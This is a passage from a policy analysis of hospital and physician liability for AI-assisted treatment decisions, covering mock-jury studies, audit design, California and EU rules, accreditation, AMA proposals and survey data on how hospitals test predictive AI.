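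The Cambridge article suggests that hospitals may benefit from presenting AI as part of a collaborative process, but they should do so only if the process is collaborative. If the logs show that physicians typically accept a dose three seconds after it appears, a patient's lawyer could make the hospital's description look dishonest.

People also blame the AI itself, although it can't be a defendant or pay compensation. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, gave 199 US adults cases about generative AI outside hospitals, such as a faked kidnapping and a loss of data. About 36% assigned some of the fault to the AI. The researchers then told participants that the AI could not bear legal fault and asked them to divide the fault again among the victim, the user and the company that deployed the system. Some of the AI's share moved to the user or the victim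 in 27% to 73% of the answers that had blamed the AI, depending on the method of calculation.

In a hospital the user is the physician, so jurors might assign her blame that they would otherwise assign to the software. None of Nguyen and colleagues' cases involved a physician, but *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) cites Johns Hopkins researchers who noted that people consistently viewed physicians as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators.

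The physician's interests and the hospital's can therefore conflict. A physician who accepts every AI recommendation may protect herself, because she looks more reasonable when she follows the AI. But she may also make the hospital a more attractive target for lawsuits, because the hospital looks worse if the AI appears to be in charge.

### How far these answers are from a verdict

A real trial could easily produce different results. Tacconelli and colleagues told participants that the physician's decision had caused the harm, which the parties in a warfarin case would probably dispute at length. Participants also heard no opposing experts. In a trial over a missed bleed, the physician's expert might testify that most radiologists would have missed it, and the patient's expert might circle it on the scan. Tobia and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say that future work could test whether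 competing testimony changes the results.

Some of the cases might never reach a jury. A physician who rejected the AI's advice and gave the standard dose got the second-lowest rating from US adults in both years. If nobody disputed that the dose was standard, an American judge would probably rule for her before trial.

Participants also answered alone, and deliberation could make the effects larger or smaller. Suppose each of 12 jurors independently had the same chance of initially siding with the patient as participants in the double-reading experiment. At least seven would initially favour the patient in 94% of juries after a single reading and in 47% after a double reading. If the initial majority usually won, the 22-point difference between individuals would become a 47-point difference between juries. But one juror who understood false discovery rates might change the others' minds.

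Imaging cases may be a poor guide to how jurors judge treatment decisions, because a missed bleed is visible in hindsight, whereas choosing a dose usually involves a trade-off. In the only treatment case in these experiments, the non-standard dose was five times the standard one. The warfarin physician is choosing between 5 mg and 5.5 mg, and participants might have cared much less about that difference.

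Most malpractice claims settle, and none of the experiments measured settlements. Lawyers consider what a jury might decide when they negotiate, so the results could still affect how much a hospital pays. But an insurer can't use a fall in blame from 75% to 53% to calculate how much less a claim would cost. The results are good evidence that agreement with AI, error rates and the order of work can each influence how people assign blame, though they are weak evidence of how large that influence would be in court.

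### What an audit could add to a defence

If jurors respond to error rates, a hospital needs to know the rates for its own patients. The developer's false discovery rate may not apply, even if the software works equally well everywhere. Suppose the AI that flagged 82 of 1,000 scans were used in a hospital where 10 patients in 1,000 have a bleed instead of 50. It would correctly flag about 8 of them and wrongly flag about 43 other patients, so 84% of its warnings would be false. A radiologist there would have a much better explanation for disagreeing with a warning than the developer's 50% rate suggests.

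The warfarin clinic could use its expert reviews to calculate a similar figure, the share of recommendations to raise a dose that were wrong for patients like this one. If that share were 5%, disclosing it would probably help a physician who followed a wrong recommendation, since she trusted software that was nearly always right. It could hurt a physician who rejected a correct recommendation, because jurors would wonder why she thought this case was among the 5%. Bernstein's group tested disagreement only with a 50% rate, so its results don't show that disclosing a low rate would help a physician who rejected a recommendation.

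A software error rate that helps the physician's defense could also hurt the hospital. If half of the software's warnings are false, the patient's lawyer may ask why the hospital was still using it. None of the experiments asked participants to judge a hospital that knew its software's error rate.

A record of independent judgement is a more promising defence for the physician. Suppose the clinic's log shows that she entered 5 mg, saw the recommendation of 5.5 mg, checked the patient's earlier readings and confirmed 5 mg. Her lawyer could present this sequence as much like the double reading. But if the clinic collects a first decision in only one visit in 20, it will have no such record for the other 19. The log could also show that she entered the right dose and then changed it to the software's wrong one, and nobody has tested how jurors would react to that.

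Written reasons might help too, but the evidence is thin. In *Irène Buvat and Ken Herrmann Talk with Alexander Stremitzer, Kevin Tobia* (Buvat, Herrmann and colleagues, 2021), Stremitzer said it would be hugely valuable for doctors to document their disagreements with AI, even when they end up following it, because the records would show where the two systematically differ. When the interviewers asked whether an explanation would change a physician's liability, Tobia said that this would need another study. A physician who writes "INR low because he missed two tablets, retest in a week" at least gives her expert witness a reason to defend.

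### Deference and needless tests

The same findings give physicians a reason to stop disagreeing with AI. Grayson Baird, who co-authored the double-reading experiment, said in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you."

The incentive is strongest when the physician is only slightly more confident in her own judgement than in the software's. Suppose a patient she injures would win 73% of the time if she had rejected the AI's advice and 50% if she had followed it, roughly as in the brain-bleed case. She believes that following the advice carries a 2% risk of injury and rejecting it a 1% risk. Her chance of injuring the patient and losing the case is then 1% if she follows the advice (2% × 50%) and 0.73% if she rejects it (1% × 73%), so rejecting it is better for both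 of them. But if rejecting the advice lowered the risk of injury only to 1.6%, her chance of injuring the patient and losing would be 1.17% (1.6% × 73%). She would then be legally safer following the advice, even though rejecting it would be better for the patient.

Physicians do think about liability when they consider using such software. Mansi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *It's still 100% on me*, interviewed 19 US physicians about an imagined AI tool for choosing drugs and doses, and found that uncertainty about liability would lead them to avoid using its output. In *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025), one physician worried about how documenting whether they accepted or rejected the advice could affect liability, and two described consulting other specialists before prescribing as a defensive practice. The remark quoted in the 2026 paper's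 title also appears in the 2025 paper, so the interviews may overlap. Both papers report physicians' fears and do not measure what they prescribed.

Hospital records show doctors increasingly agreeing with AI. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings at first and 12% by the second year. Fear of lawsuits may have contributed, but they may also have learned that the AI was usually right. As with any falling override rate, only a review of the cases could distinguish between these explanations.

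A physician who doesn't want to accept or reject a warning can order another test. Bernstein told Bettelheim he was concerned about this kind of defensive medicine, which raises costs and makes patients anxious. The concern is plausible, but *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the claim that AI increases defensive testing as an untested hypothesis.

The closest experimental evidence comes from *Directional AI Advice*, in which Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) randomly offered patients at a Chinese hospital a chatbot to use before their appointments. The offer raised the share of visits that included a diagnostic test by 2.7 percentage points, from 23%. The chatbot usually added warnings when it discussed medicines, but it recommended tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. Chen and colleagues attribute this pattern to developers' own concerns about liability. The experiment shows that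 cautious AI can increase testing through what patients ask for, but not that physicians order tests because they fear a jury.

Some extra tests would also be worthwhile. Suppose that, of the 82 patients the AI flagged in the earlier example, the radiologist would have dismissed the warnings for 38, 35 of them correctly and 3 wrongly. If she orders another scan for all 38, then 35 patients have a scan they didn't need and 3 have a bleed she would have missed. Many hospitals would accept that trade-off for brain bleeds, though a repeat scan could delay treatment for a patient having a stroke. They might not accept it for lung nodules, where a harmless nodule can lead to a biopsy. A hospital can measure its own trade-off by counting the tests physicians order after disagreeing with the AI, and how many of those tests change the patient's treatment.

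## Laws, accreditation standards and proposals to reassign liability

Regulators can require hospitals to take precautions before a patient is hurt, whereas jurors consider those precautions only afterward. Legislators can also decide in advance who pays when the software is wrong. The table lists the main rules that affect how hospitals check AI advice.

| Rule | Whom it binds | What a hospital must check or record | Enforcer | Status in December 2026 |
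| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US Medicare quality condition (42 CFR 482.21) | Hospitals that treat Medicare patients | Quality of care and adverse events, with no mention of AI | Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services | In force |
| US anti-discrimination rule (45 CFR 92.210) | Providers that receive federal health funds | Tools that use race, sex, age or similar traits as inputs | Office for Civil Rights | Duties began on 1 May 2025 |
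| US certification rule for health records (45 CFR 170.315(b)(11)) | Developers of certified records | Nothing | Federal health IT office | Began in January 2025; cutback proposed in December 2025 |
| US guidance on decision-support software | Software makers | Nothing directly | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Revised in January 2026 |
| California SB 503 | Developers, hospitals, clinics and practices | Biased effects on patients | None named | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
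| California AB 1979 | Hospitals, clinics and practices | No specific record | Professional licensing boards | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Organisations that use high-risk AI | Operation of the system, input data and logs | National authorities | Not yet applicable to medical devices |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Manufacturers, importers and some other sellers | Nothing, unless the hospital counts as a manufacturer | National courts | National laws due on 9 December 2026 |
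| England's DCB0160 standard | NHS organisations that deploy health software | Hazards, and the measures that control them | NHS commissioners, through contracts | Mandatory |

None of these rules expressly requires a hospital to measure how often treatment advice is wrong, or how often its physicians are right to reject it.

### Federal rules in the United States

American hospitals that receive Medicare payments must already run a quality programme that covers the whole institution, analyses adverse events and acts on the results. Such a programme could easily cover a failed link between the pharmacy and the dosing software. But the rule has no requirements specific to software, so a hospital could satisfy an inspector with good audits of infections and falls.

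The anti-discrimination rule, which the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued in 2024 under the Affordable Care Act, is more specific. It covers any "patient care decision support tool", including paper flowcharts. A hospital must make continuing, reasonable efforts to find tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input. It must then make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each. AI-WAR, the warfarin model tested in Changsha, uses age, so an American hospital that adopted it would have to consider whether it treats older patients unfairly.

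HHS explained that what counts as "reasonable" would depend partly on the hospital's size and resources, what the developer had disclosed, and whether the hospital had a process for evaluating its tools. A hospital with a written process and subgroup results would therefore be in a better position during an investigation, although the rule requires neither.

A model can leave out race and still dose one group badly, perhaps because the training data included few members of that group. The general ban on discrimination covers such a model, but the duty to search does not, because race isn't an input.

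Physicians' groups disagree about whether federal oversight goes too far or not far enough. In *For health AI to work, physicians and patients have to trust it*, the AMA objected that the anti-discrimination rule exposes physicians to penalties for relying on a tool that turns out to discriminate. The Minnesota Medical Association's *MMA AI Task Force Summary Report and Recommendations* (2026) describes the Office for Civil Rights' authority as too limited to ensure that hospitals adopt AI appropriately. Both can be right, because a rule can worry individual physicians without requiring hospitals to test their AI tools.

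To find out whether a model is likely to fail for some patients, a hospital needs to know how the developer built it. The certification rule for electronic health records was meant to help by requiring that, when a record's developer supplies a predictive model, users can see 31 facts about it, including its intended use, its training data and how it performed in outside tests. The rule does not require hospitals to read this information. In December 2025 the federal health IT office proposed removing these "model card" requirements as part of a large cut in certification rules. A hospital should check whether the change is final before relying on the rule, and can ask for the same facts in its purchase contract.

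The FDA regulates some decision-support software as a medical device. Congress exempted software for health professionals that meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a scan or a heart tracing.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a guideline.
- It supports a professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
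- It lets the professional review the basis for its recommendation independently, so that she does not have to rely mainly on the software.

Under its 2022 guidance, the FDA generally treated software as a device if it gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options. Under the January 2026 guidance, the agency no longer intends to enforce device requirements against such software when only one option is clinically appropriate, provided that the software meets the other conditions. The fourth condition is still difficult to meet for software that advises on urgent decisions, because the physician may have no time to review anything.

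Whether the warfarin software qualifies would depend largely on what the physician can see. She can review the basis for the 5.5 mg dose if the screen shows the INR readings, the other drugs and the method of calculation, but not if it shows only the dose. A list of the drugs the software had on record could also reveal that the co-trimoxazole was missing, so the fourth condition may be useful even when it keeps a product outside FDA oversight.

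The exemption makes auditing harder because hospitals' duty to report harm from medical devices doesn't cover software that isn't a device. Hospitals must report deaths that a device may have caused to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer, within ten working days. According to *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026), the FDA is considering whether AI-enabled devices need a new regulatory framework, but this would not bring every kind of clinical AI under the agency's authority.

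### California's rules on bias and independent judgement

On 30 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about how hospitals use decision-support systems. Most American legislation on health AI that year concerned other problems. KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* (2026) counts eight states that limited insurers' use of AI to deny coverage and at least five that restricted AI in mental health care.

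The first, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 503* (2026), concerns biased impacts, which include worse access, care or outcomes for patients because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Developers and hospitals must make reasonable efforts to identify systems with a known or foreseeable risk of biased impacts. Hospitals must then monitor those systems regularly and take "reasonable and proportionate steps" to reduce the risk.

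California's duty is broader than the federal search duty because it depends on the risk to patients rather than on the model's inputs. For the systems identified as risky, developers must also disclose to hospitals summaries of the training data, how they evaluated the system, and how they recommend monitoring it. California hospitals would therefore keep access to some of the information that the federal proposal would remove.

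But SB 503 doesn't require the advice to be good. If a dosing system is wrong for 20% of patients in every group, the hospital will find no bias and has no reason under the law to go further. The law also doesn't define "regularly". Suppose a clinic reviews 20 recommendations a week and a tenth of its patients belong to a particular ethnic group. With the CUSUM chart described earlier, it would need about 110 reviews from that group to detect a doubling of the error rate. At two a week, this would take a little over a year, so the clinic could monitor every week and still miss the problem for most of that time.

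An earlier version of the bill went further by including independent third-party audits of compliance from 2030, as proposed by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The California Hospital Association replied that it knew of only one company in California that claimed to do such audits, and that no accepted standards existed for the auditors' skills or the software's performance. It also complained that the bill was unclear about whether auditors would assess the hospital's efforts or the software.

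Those objections were good arguments against starting immediately but weaker ones against a requirement several years away, which would have given somebody a reason to write the standards. The enacted law has no audit clause, requires no annual report and names no penalty, so a hospital will largely judge its own monitoring unless a patient sues or a regulator finds another basis for acting.

The second law, according to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), requires a hospital to take reasonable steps to ensure that a licensed professional "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment" when decision-support software informs a patient's care. It also prohibits the hospital from letting AI independently perform a clinical function that the law reserves for licensed professionals.

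The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) names the California Nurses Association as the bill's sponsor. An earlier version of the bill would have required hospitals to make sure that no clinical decision rested solely on software. The California Hospital Association argued that hospitals could not ensure this, because the duty fell on them but concerned what clinicians did. The association became neutral after amendments, according to its *Bill Tracker* (2026).

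The change matters because physicians can be able to judge independently without doing so. If every physician at the warfarin clinic accepts the recommended dose within three seconds, the clinic may still comply with the law, since any of them could have entered a different dose. An audit would be the obvious way to discover that they weren't checking the recommendations, but the law doesn't require one.

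AB 1979 is more useful against open pressure. A hospital that penalised physicians for agreeing with the software less than 90% of the time would struggle to argue that it had protected their judgement. But the law could be difficult to enforce against the hospital. It gives the medical boards authority over violations by physicians, and licensing boards can seek an injunction when a violation amounts to practising without a licence. It preserves other remedies but creates no specific fine for a hospital that sets such a target.

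### The vetoed protection for overrides

A third California bill, AB 2575, would have barred employers from retaliating against a worker "based solely" on overriding or relying on a decision-support system, in the version that the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) reviewed in May. Workers would still have had to meet the standard of care.

A superseding cause is a later act that ends an earlier wrongdoer's liability. In the warfarin case, the developer or the hospital might argue that the physician's failure to ask about new drugs was a superseding cause. The bill, as published in LegiScan's *Bill Text*, would also have barred anyone who developed, modified, selected or deployed the system from arguing that a failure to override it was a superseding cause. The physician could still have been liable for her own carelessness.

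The California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026), written for a coalition that included physicians' representatives, argued that the bill would let clinicians override potentially life-saving advice without review. It also warned that a hospital could become liable for using peer review or discipline to respond to a bad override, and that small hospitals would be least able to handle the paperwork.

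The first argument overstates the bill's effect, at least in the May version, because a careless override would still have breached the standard of care. The second is stronger. Suppose reviewers find that a physician wrongly rejected 15 correct recommendations, and the hospital restricts her practice. She would call this retaliation for overriding the software, while the hospital would say it was responding to poor decisions. The word "solely" would have allowed the hospital that defense, but it would also have let a less scrupulous employer punish an override by adding a second complaint to the file.

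Newsom vetoed the bill. Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026) reports that he found the "solely based on" test impractical and thought that the labor commissioner, who would have received workers' complaints, lacked the medical expertise to judge clinical standards. A panel of independent clinicians could have addressed the objection about expertise.

Another new law, SB 947, may give California physicians limited help from 1 July 2027. Employers will need evidence beyond an automated system's output before they discipline or dismiss someone. If software ranked physicians by how often they disagreed with its advice, a manager would probably have to look at other evidence, such as the cases themselves, before punishing the physician who disagreed most. Reviewing those cases would be a small audit, limited to decisions where the physician overrode the software.

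### Article 26 of the EU's AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, an organisation that uses an AI system is a deployer. Much AI software that recommends treatment will count as high-risk, because EU device law generally requires an outside body to assess it before sale. Systems that only apply rules written by people may fall outside the Act.

Under Article 26, a hospital that deploys a high-risk system must:

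- use it according to the manufacturer's instructions
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- ensure that any input data under its control are relevant and sufficiently representative
- monitor the system, and suspend its use and notify the manufacturer and the authorities if it may present a risk
- keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months.

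The duty on input data is most relevant to the man on co-trimoxazole. If the hospital controlled the link that failed to pass on his prescription, it could not simply blame the model. The monitoring duty is harder to assess because it depends on the manufacturer's instructions, which might specify a monthly review of a sample of doses or be so vague that the hospital has to decide for itself how to monitor.

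The Act gives unusually direct support to physicians who disagree with software. Article 14 requires manufacturers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can disregard or reverse the output and remain aware of automation bias. The hospital must then give those people the authority to override the system. A hospital that punished well-founded overrides would find it hard to show that it had given them that authority.

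The Act requires hospitals to keep logs for only six months, which is short compared with the time patients have to sue. An injured patient may not find a lawyer for a year, and the new Product Liability Directive generally allows three years to sue after the patient learns of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. A hospital could comply with the Act and still delete the only record of what the software received. Keeping logs for as long as patients can sue would be safer for patients and for any hospital whose software worked properly.

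These duties don't yet apply to AI in medical devices. The Act originally set a date of 2 August 2027, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone it to 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are largely exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities have a separate deadline in 2030. The European Commission has also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where Article 26 would not apply directly. If legislators accept this, the warfarin clinic may never have these duties.

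Once the duties apply, breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but each country decides to what extent public bodies can be fined. A public hospital could therefore face less financial pressure than a private one using the same software.

One existing European duty resembles an audit more closely. Hospitals that make medical devices, including software, for their own use must review experience from clinical use and correct any problems. The duty covers a hospital that builds its own dosing model but not one that buys the same model from a company.

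### The new Product Liability Directive

The directive makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness, and it expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. Member states must have national rules in place by 9 December 2026. The rules cover products that reach the market or enter service after that date, so most systems now in hospitals remain under the old law.

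The EU's revised Product Liability Directive helps patients who can show that software made an error but not why, a problem that caused several American plaintiffs to lose their cases. If a patient presents a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the defect or link is likely.

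The directive also resembles the defeated California proposal in that a manufacturer can't reduce what it owes the patient even if a third party, such as a physician, contributed to the injury. If the model doesn't account for a known drug interaction and the physician fails to notice, the manufacturer may have to compensate the patient in full, but it can try to recover part of the money from the hospital under national law. The hospital would then want records showing that it had tested the software and trained its physicians.

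A hospital can become a manufacturer if it builds software for its own use or substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control. Retraining a dosing model on local patients to correct for drift may make it more accurate, but it may also expose the hospital to strict liability. Asking the developer to retrain it would usually be legally safer, though slower.

Patients who believe a hospital was careless still have to rely on national negligence law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier, but abandoned it in 2025.

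### England's safety standard for health software

England's DCB0160 standard applies to health IT systems whether or not they use AI. An NHS organisation that deploys such a system must appoint a clinical safety officer, a senior clinician trained in risk management. Staff record hazards in a log, decide how to control them and explain in a safety case why the system is acceptable. They must revisit this work when the system changes or an incident reveals a new hazard.

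A warfarin clinic's hazard log might contain the entry "dosing software does not receive a new prescription". The control could be to have the physician ask about new prescriptions at every visit, and the safety officer would need evidence that this worked. This process is close to the mapping stage in Liu and colleagues' audit. But the standard doesn't require reviewers to score a random sample of recommendations, so a hospital could have a complete hazard log without knowing how often the software's recommendations are wrong.

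### Joint Commission certification

The Joint Commission accredits American hospitals, and Medicare can accept its accreditation as evidence that a hospital meets federal conditions. In September 2025 the Joint Commission published guidance on the responsible use of AI with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), which develops standards for medical AI. Yoo, Ratican and colleagues describe the guidance as non-binding in *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*. It covers governance, privacy, data security, safety reporting and bias. The trade magazine 24x7 reports that it also calls for policies on local validation and monitoring.

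The Joint Commission followed with a voluntary certification for responsible AI use in June 2026. Its standards cover five areas: governance; data management; reduction of risk and bias; monitoring and validation; and transparency, education and training (Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*). Reviewers may check, for example, whether the hospital has written policies on permitted and prohibited uses of AI and a plan for dealing with biased algorithms (Digital Health Insights' *Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification* (2026)). A hospital doesn't need Joint Commission accreditation to apply (MedWrench).

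The certification assesses the organisation, not individual tools. A reviewer could establish that the warfarin clinic has a monitoring plan and a committee that receives the results, but the certificate would not mean that 5.5 mg was the right dose for any patient.

CHAI released its governance playbooks at about the same time. They cover eight subjects:

- organisational AI policy
- organisational structure
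- resources
- management of AI throughout its life
- risk and impact assessments
- data management
- third parties, such as vendors
- education, training and feedback.

The law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman (2026) describes the playbooks as a practical framework for hospitals that want the certification. More than 100 healthcare organisations, including community health centres, contributed to them. Each hospital is supposed to adapt the controls to its own circumstances, which is sensible but means two hospitals can follow the same playbook and review very different numbers of cases.

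Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a large New Jersey network, announced in July that it was the first health network to earn the certificate. Early applicants are likely to be organisations that already had committees and data scientists, so anyone who later compares certified and uncertified hospitals could easily mistake pre-existing differences for effects of the certificate.

The certification may still affect hospitals that never apply. Jurors in *Darling* could consider accreditation standards, and a patient's lawyer could use the Joint Commission's guidance in the same way, to show that monitoring was feasible and that hospitals knew about it. The hospital would reply that the guidance was voluntary, but that argument will weaken if most of its competitors adopt the guidance.

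### The American Medical Association's proposals

The AMA has asked for more audits of AI tools and less liability for physicians. In June 2026 its House of Delegates, which sets its policy, called for regular audits of AI-driven clinical review tools. TechTarget's *AMA takes aim at AI prior auth* reports that these would include comprehensive annual reviews and could also follow significant changes to a model, its training data or clinical guidelines. An earlier AMA statement quoted by Medical Economics supported limiting physicians' liability for AI while keeping to "current legal approaches".

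The AMA then addressed accountability for mistakes in a non-binding framework of 13 October for AI agents that perform clinical functions (Kallur, *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*). The framework bases accountability on each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risk and ability to prevent harm. Later that month, an AMA issue brief divided responsibility for clinical AI among physicians, developers and healthcare organisations. The AMA argued that physicians shouldn't have to be the safeguard against patient harm from AI when they don't control much of how others build and deploy it, according to Vaidya (2026), *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*.

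Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* that the brief also targets vendors' indemnification clauses. Under such a clause, one party agrees to cover another's losses. If a hospital promises to cover the developer's losses from lawsuits, a law that makes the developer liable may change little, because the hospital will still pay.

On 9 November the House of Delegates adopted a stronger policy. NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* reports that the AMA will seek laws protecting physicians who choose not to use an AI tool or who reject its recommendation. The policy places liability on the vendor, manufacturer or distributor instead of the physician when a defective product harms a patient. Bettelheim adds that the AMA wants protection for physicians who use a product as intended, and laws requiring AI companies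 to carry enough insurance and disclose performance data.

The policy treats mandatory use separately. If a hospital, health system, insurer or technology vendor requires the use of a particular AI product and this leads to a harmful error, the AMA wants that organisation to be responsible. This follows the framework's principle that whoever has control should bear the liability, and it would give hospitals a strong reason to test a product before requiring it.

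The effect of the AMA's proposal would depend heavily on what counts as required. A hospital could call its dosing software optional and still rank physicians by how often they followed it. If legislators adopted the proposal, they would need to treat penalties, pay and rankings as forms of compulsion, or hospitals could avoid liability while still pressuring physicians to follow the software.

The protection for refusing advice is more troubling. Reviewers judged most refusals in Seoul to be sound, but very few of those in Kenya. Complete protection would cover a physician who ignored a correct warning without reading it. It might also protect her employer, because vicarious liability usually depends on the employee's negligence. A narrower law could provide that disagreeing with AI is not by itself evidence of negligence, while still letting the patient prove that the decision was careless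 for other reasons.

### The replies from hospitals and device makers

Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to be responsible for monitoring performance, because it can be hard to find flaws in a "black box". AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants the FDA to keep its current approach to devices that use generative AI. It opposes post-sale monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk.

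The hospitals' argument is only partly convincing. Auditors can test a model without access to its internals, and only the hospital is likely to notice that its own pharmacy link has failed. However, a developer can see patterns across hundreds of hospitals that no single hospital could detect. AdvaMed is right that low-risk products need less monitoring, but that is a reason to match the amount of monitoring to the risk.

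If hospitals passed monitoring to developers, and developers avoided additional monitoring after sale, both could get much of what they want without anyone reviewing enough cases. In their interviews, Owens and colleagues found a similar gap.

The Federation of State Medical Boards, whose members license and discipline American physicians, has taken a different position from the AMA. KFF reports that the federation's leaders have argued for governing AI through existing systems of medical accountability, with physicians answerable for how they use it. A working group met in October to draft recommendations, which will not bind state boards, on clinical AI that operates with little or no physician supervision.

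### How moving liability changes the incentive

SB 503, DCB0160 and, if it ever applies to medical devices, Article 26 come closest to requiring an audit, but each requires only part of one. The federal anti-discrimination rule requires hospitals to look for certain tools but not to measure their errors. Joint Commission certification is voluntary. AB 1979 protects a physician's ability to disagree but does not require anyone to check how well she uses it.

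Liability can fill some of these gaps if the hospital expects to pay for mistakes that an audit could have found. Suppose an audit costs $80,000 a year and prevents injuries that would have led to $200,000 in compensation. A hospital that pays all the compensation saves $120,000 by auditing. If a new law moves 70% of the compensation to the developer, the audit still prevents the same injuries but saves the hospital only $60,000 in compensation, so the hospital loses $20,000 by auditing.

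The hospital's audit would now save the developer $140,000, so the developer could sensibly pay for it, perhaps by offering a discount to hospitals that share their results. But the developer would have to trust the hospital to do the work, and the hospital would have to hand over records that the developer could use to blame the hospital. A small clinic might lack the bargaining power to get a discount.

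The AMA's proposals would therefore have opposite effects on hospitals' incentive to audit. Making hospitals responsible for software whose use they make compulsory would strengthen that incentive. So would banning contracts that shift liability back to a developer's customers, if the developer then required proof of safe use. Moving all liability for defective software to the vendor would weaken the incentive, particularly if courts treated a missing prescription as a software defect. AB 2575 would have strengthened it by keeping hospitals liable even when a physician failed to catch an error.

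Legislators could protect physicians and preserve hospitals' incentive to audit by making any reduction in a hospital's liability conditional on an audit. To qualify, the hospital might have to test the software on its own patients, review random samples of both accepted and rejected advice, and report serious errors to the developer. A hospital that failed to do this would pay more for the injuries it had made no effort to find, but its physicians could keep their protection, since most of them can't order an audit.

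## What surveys and insurance terms show about hospitals' reasons to audit

Tying a hospital's liability to its audits will work only if hospitals respond to liability. National surveys show how many hospitals test their software and which ones do, but not why. Insurance terms show one way the cost of lawsuits could reach a hospital before anyone sues it.

### How many hospitals test their AI

The main source is the annual information technology survey by the American Hospital Association (AHA), the hospitals' trade body. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) analysed the 2025 round in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*. The AHA sent the survey to chief executives and asked them to have the person who knew most about the hospital's IT complete it. Fifty-five percent of non-federal acute care hospitals replied. Richwine and colleagues used 2,203 replies,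 weighted to represent the whole country.

Among the hospitals surveyed, 81% used some form of AI, 77% used generative AI (mostly to write notes), and 69% used predictive AI. About 41% used AI to recommend treatments.

The federal health IT office, ONC, reported that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. ONC counted only models built into the electronic health record and left out hospitals that answered "don't know". Richwine and colleagues included models outside the record and treated "don't know" as not using AI, so their lower figure does not necessarily mean that use declined.

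The American Hospital Association also asked about testing in its *2025 AHA Annual Survey Information Technology Supplement* (2025), but Richwine and colleagues do not report those answers. ONC's analysis of the 2024 survey reports that year's answers. In 2024, the association asked hospitals what share of their predictive models they had evaluated with their own data or their health system's, and 51% of hospitals responded to the survey. The percentages below are for hospitals that used predictive models.

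| What the hospital evaluated | At least a few models, 2024 | All or most models, 2023 | All or most models, 2024 | Don't know, 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 82% | 63% | 71% | 15% |
| Bias | 74% | 44% | 57% | 21% |
| Performance after deployment | 79% | Not asked | 58% | 18% |

About 3% of hospitals said they had tested no model for accuracy. Five times as many said they didn't know, even though the AHA had asked for the best-informed person to answer the survey.

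*Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* reports nearly the same rates, but it uses the same survey, so the match supports the calculations without showing that the hospitals answered accurately. An earlier study in *Health Affairs*, led by Paige Nong, used the 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals. It found that 61% of the hospitals using predictive models had tested them locally for accuracy and 44% for bias, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*.

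In *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025) found that 46.7% of the hospitals using predictive models in 2024 had evaluated most or all of them for accuracy, for bias and after deployment. Another 32.6% had done none of the three for most of their models.

In 2024, 40% of hospitals that did all three kinds of evaluation already used generative AI, compared with 61% of those that did only one. The hospitals that did all three may have been more careful, but many of them planned to start using it within a year.

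### Which hospitals test

ONC also compared types of hospital. It didn't label the measure, but the figures match the 2024 rates for "all or most models."

| Type of hospital | Accuracy | Bias | After deployment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Small | 65% | 52% | 53% |
| Large | 74% | 61% | 65% |
| Critical access (very small and remote) | 59% | 47% | 47% |
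| Government-owned | 53% | 43% | 48% |
| Non-profit | 72% | 55% | 56% |
| For-profit | 83% | 83% | 81% |
| Uses the leading supplier of health records | 80% | 64% | 63% |
| Uses another supplier | 52% | 45% | 49% |

Belonging to a system makes a much bigger difference than size, perhaps because hospitals in a system can share the fixed costs of monitoring. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* reports that Nong's team found more local evaluation at hospitals with high operating margins and at those that had built their own models.

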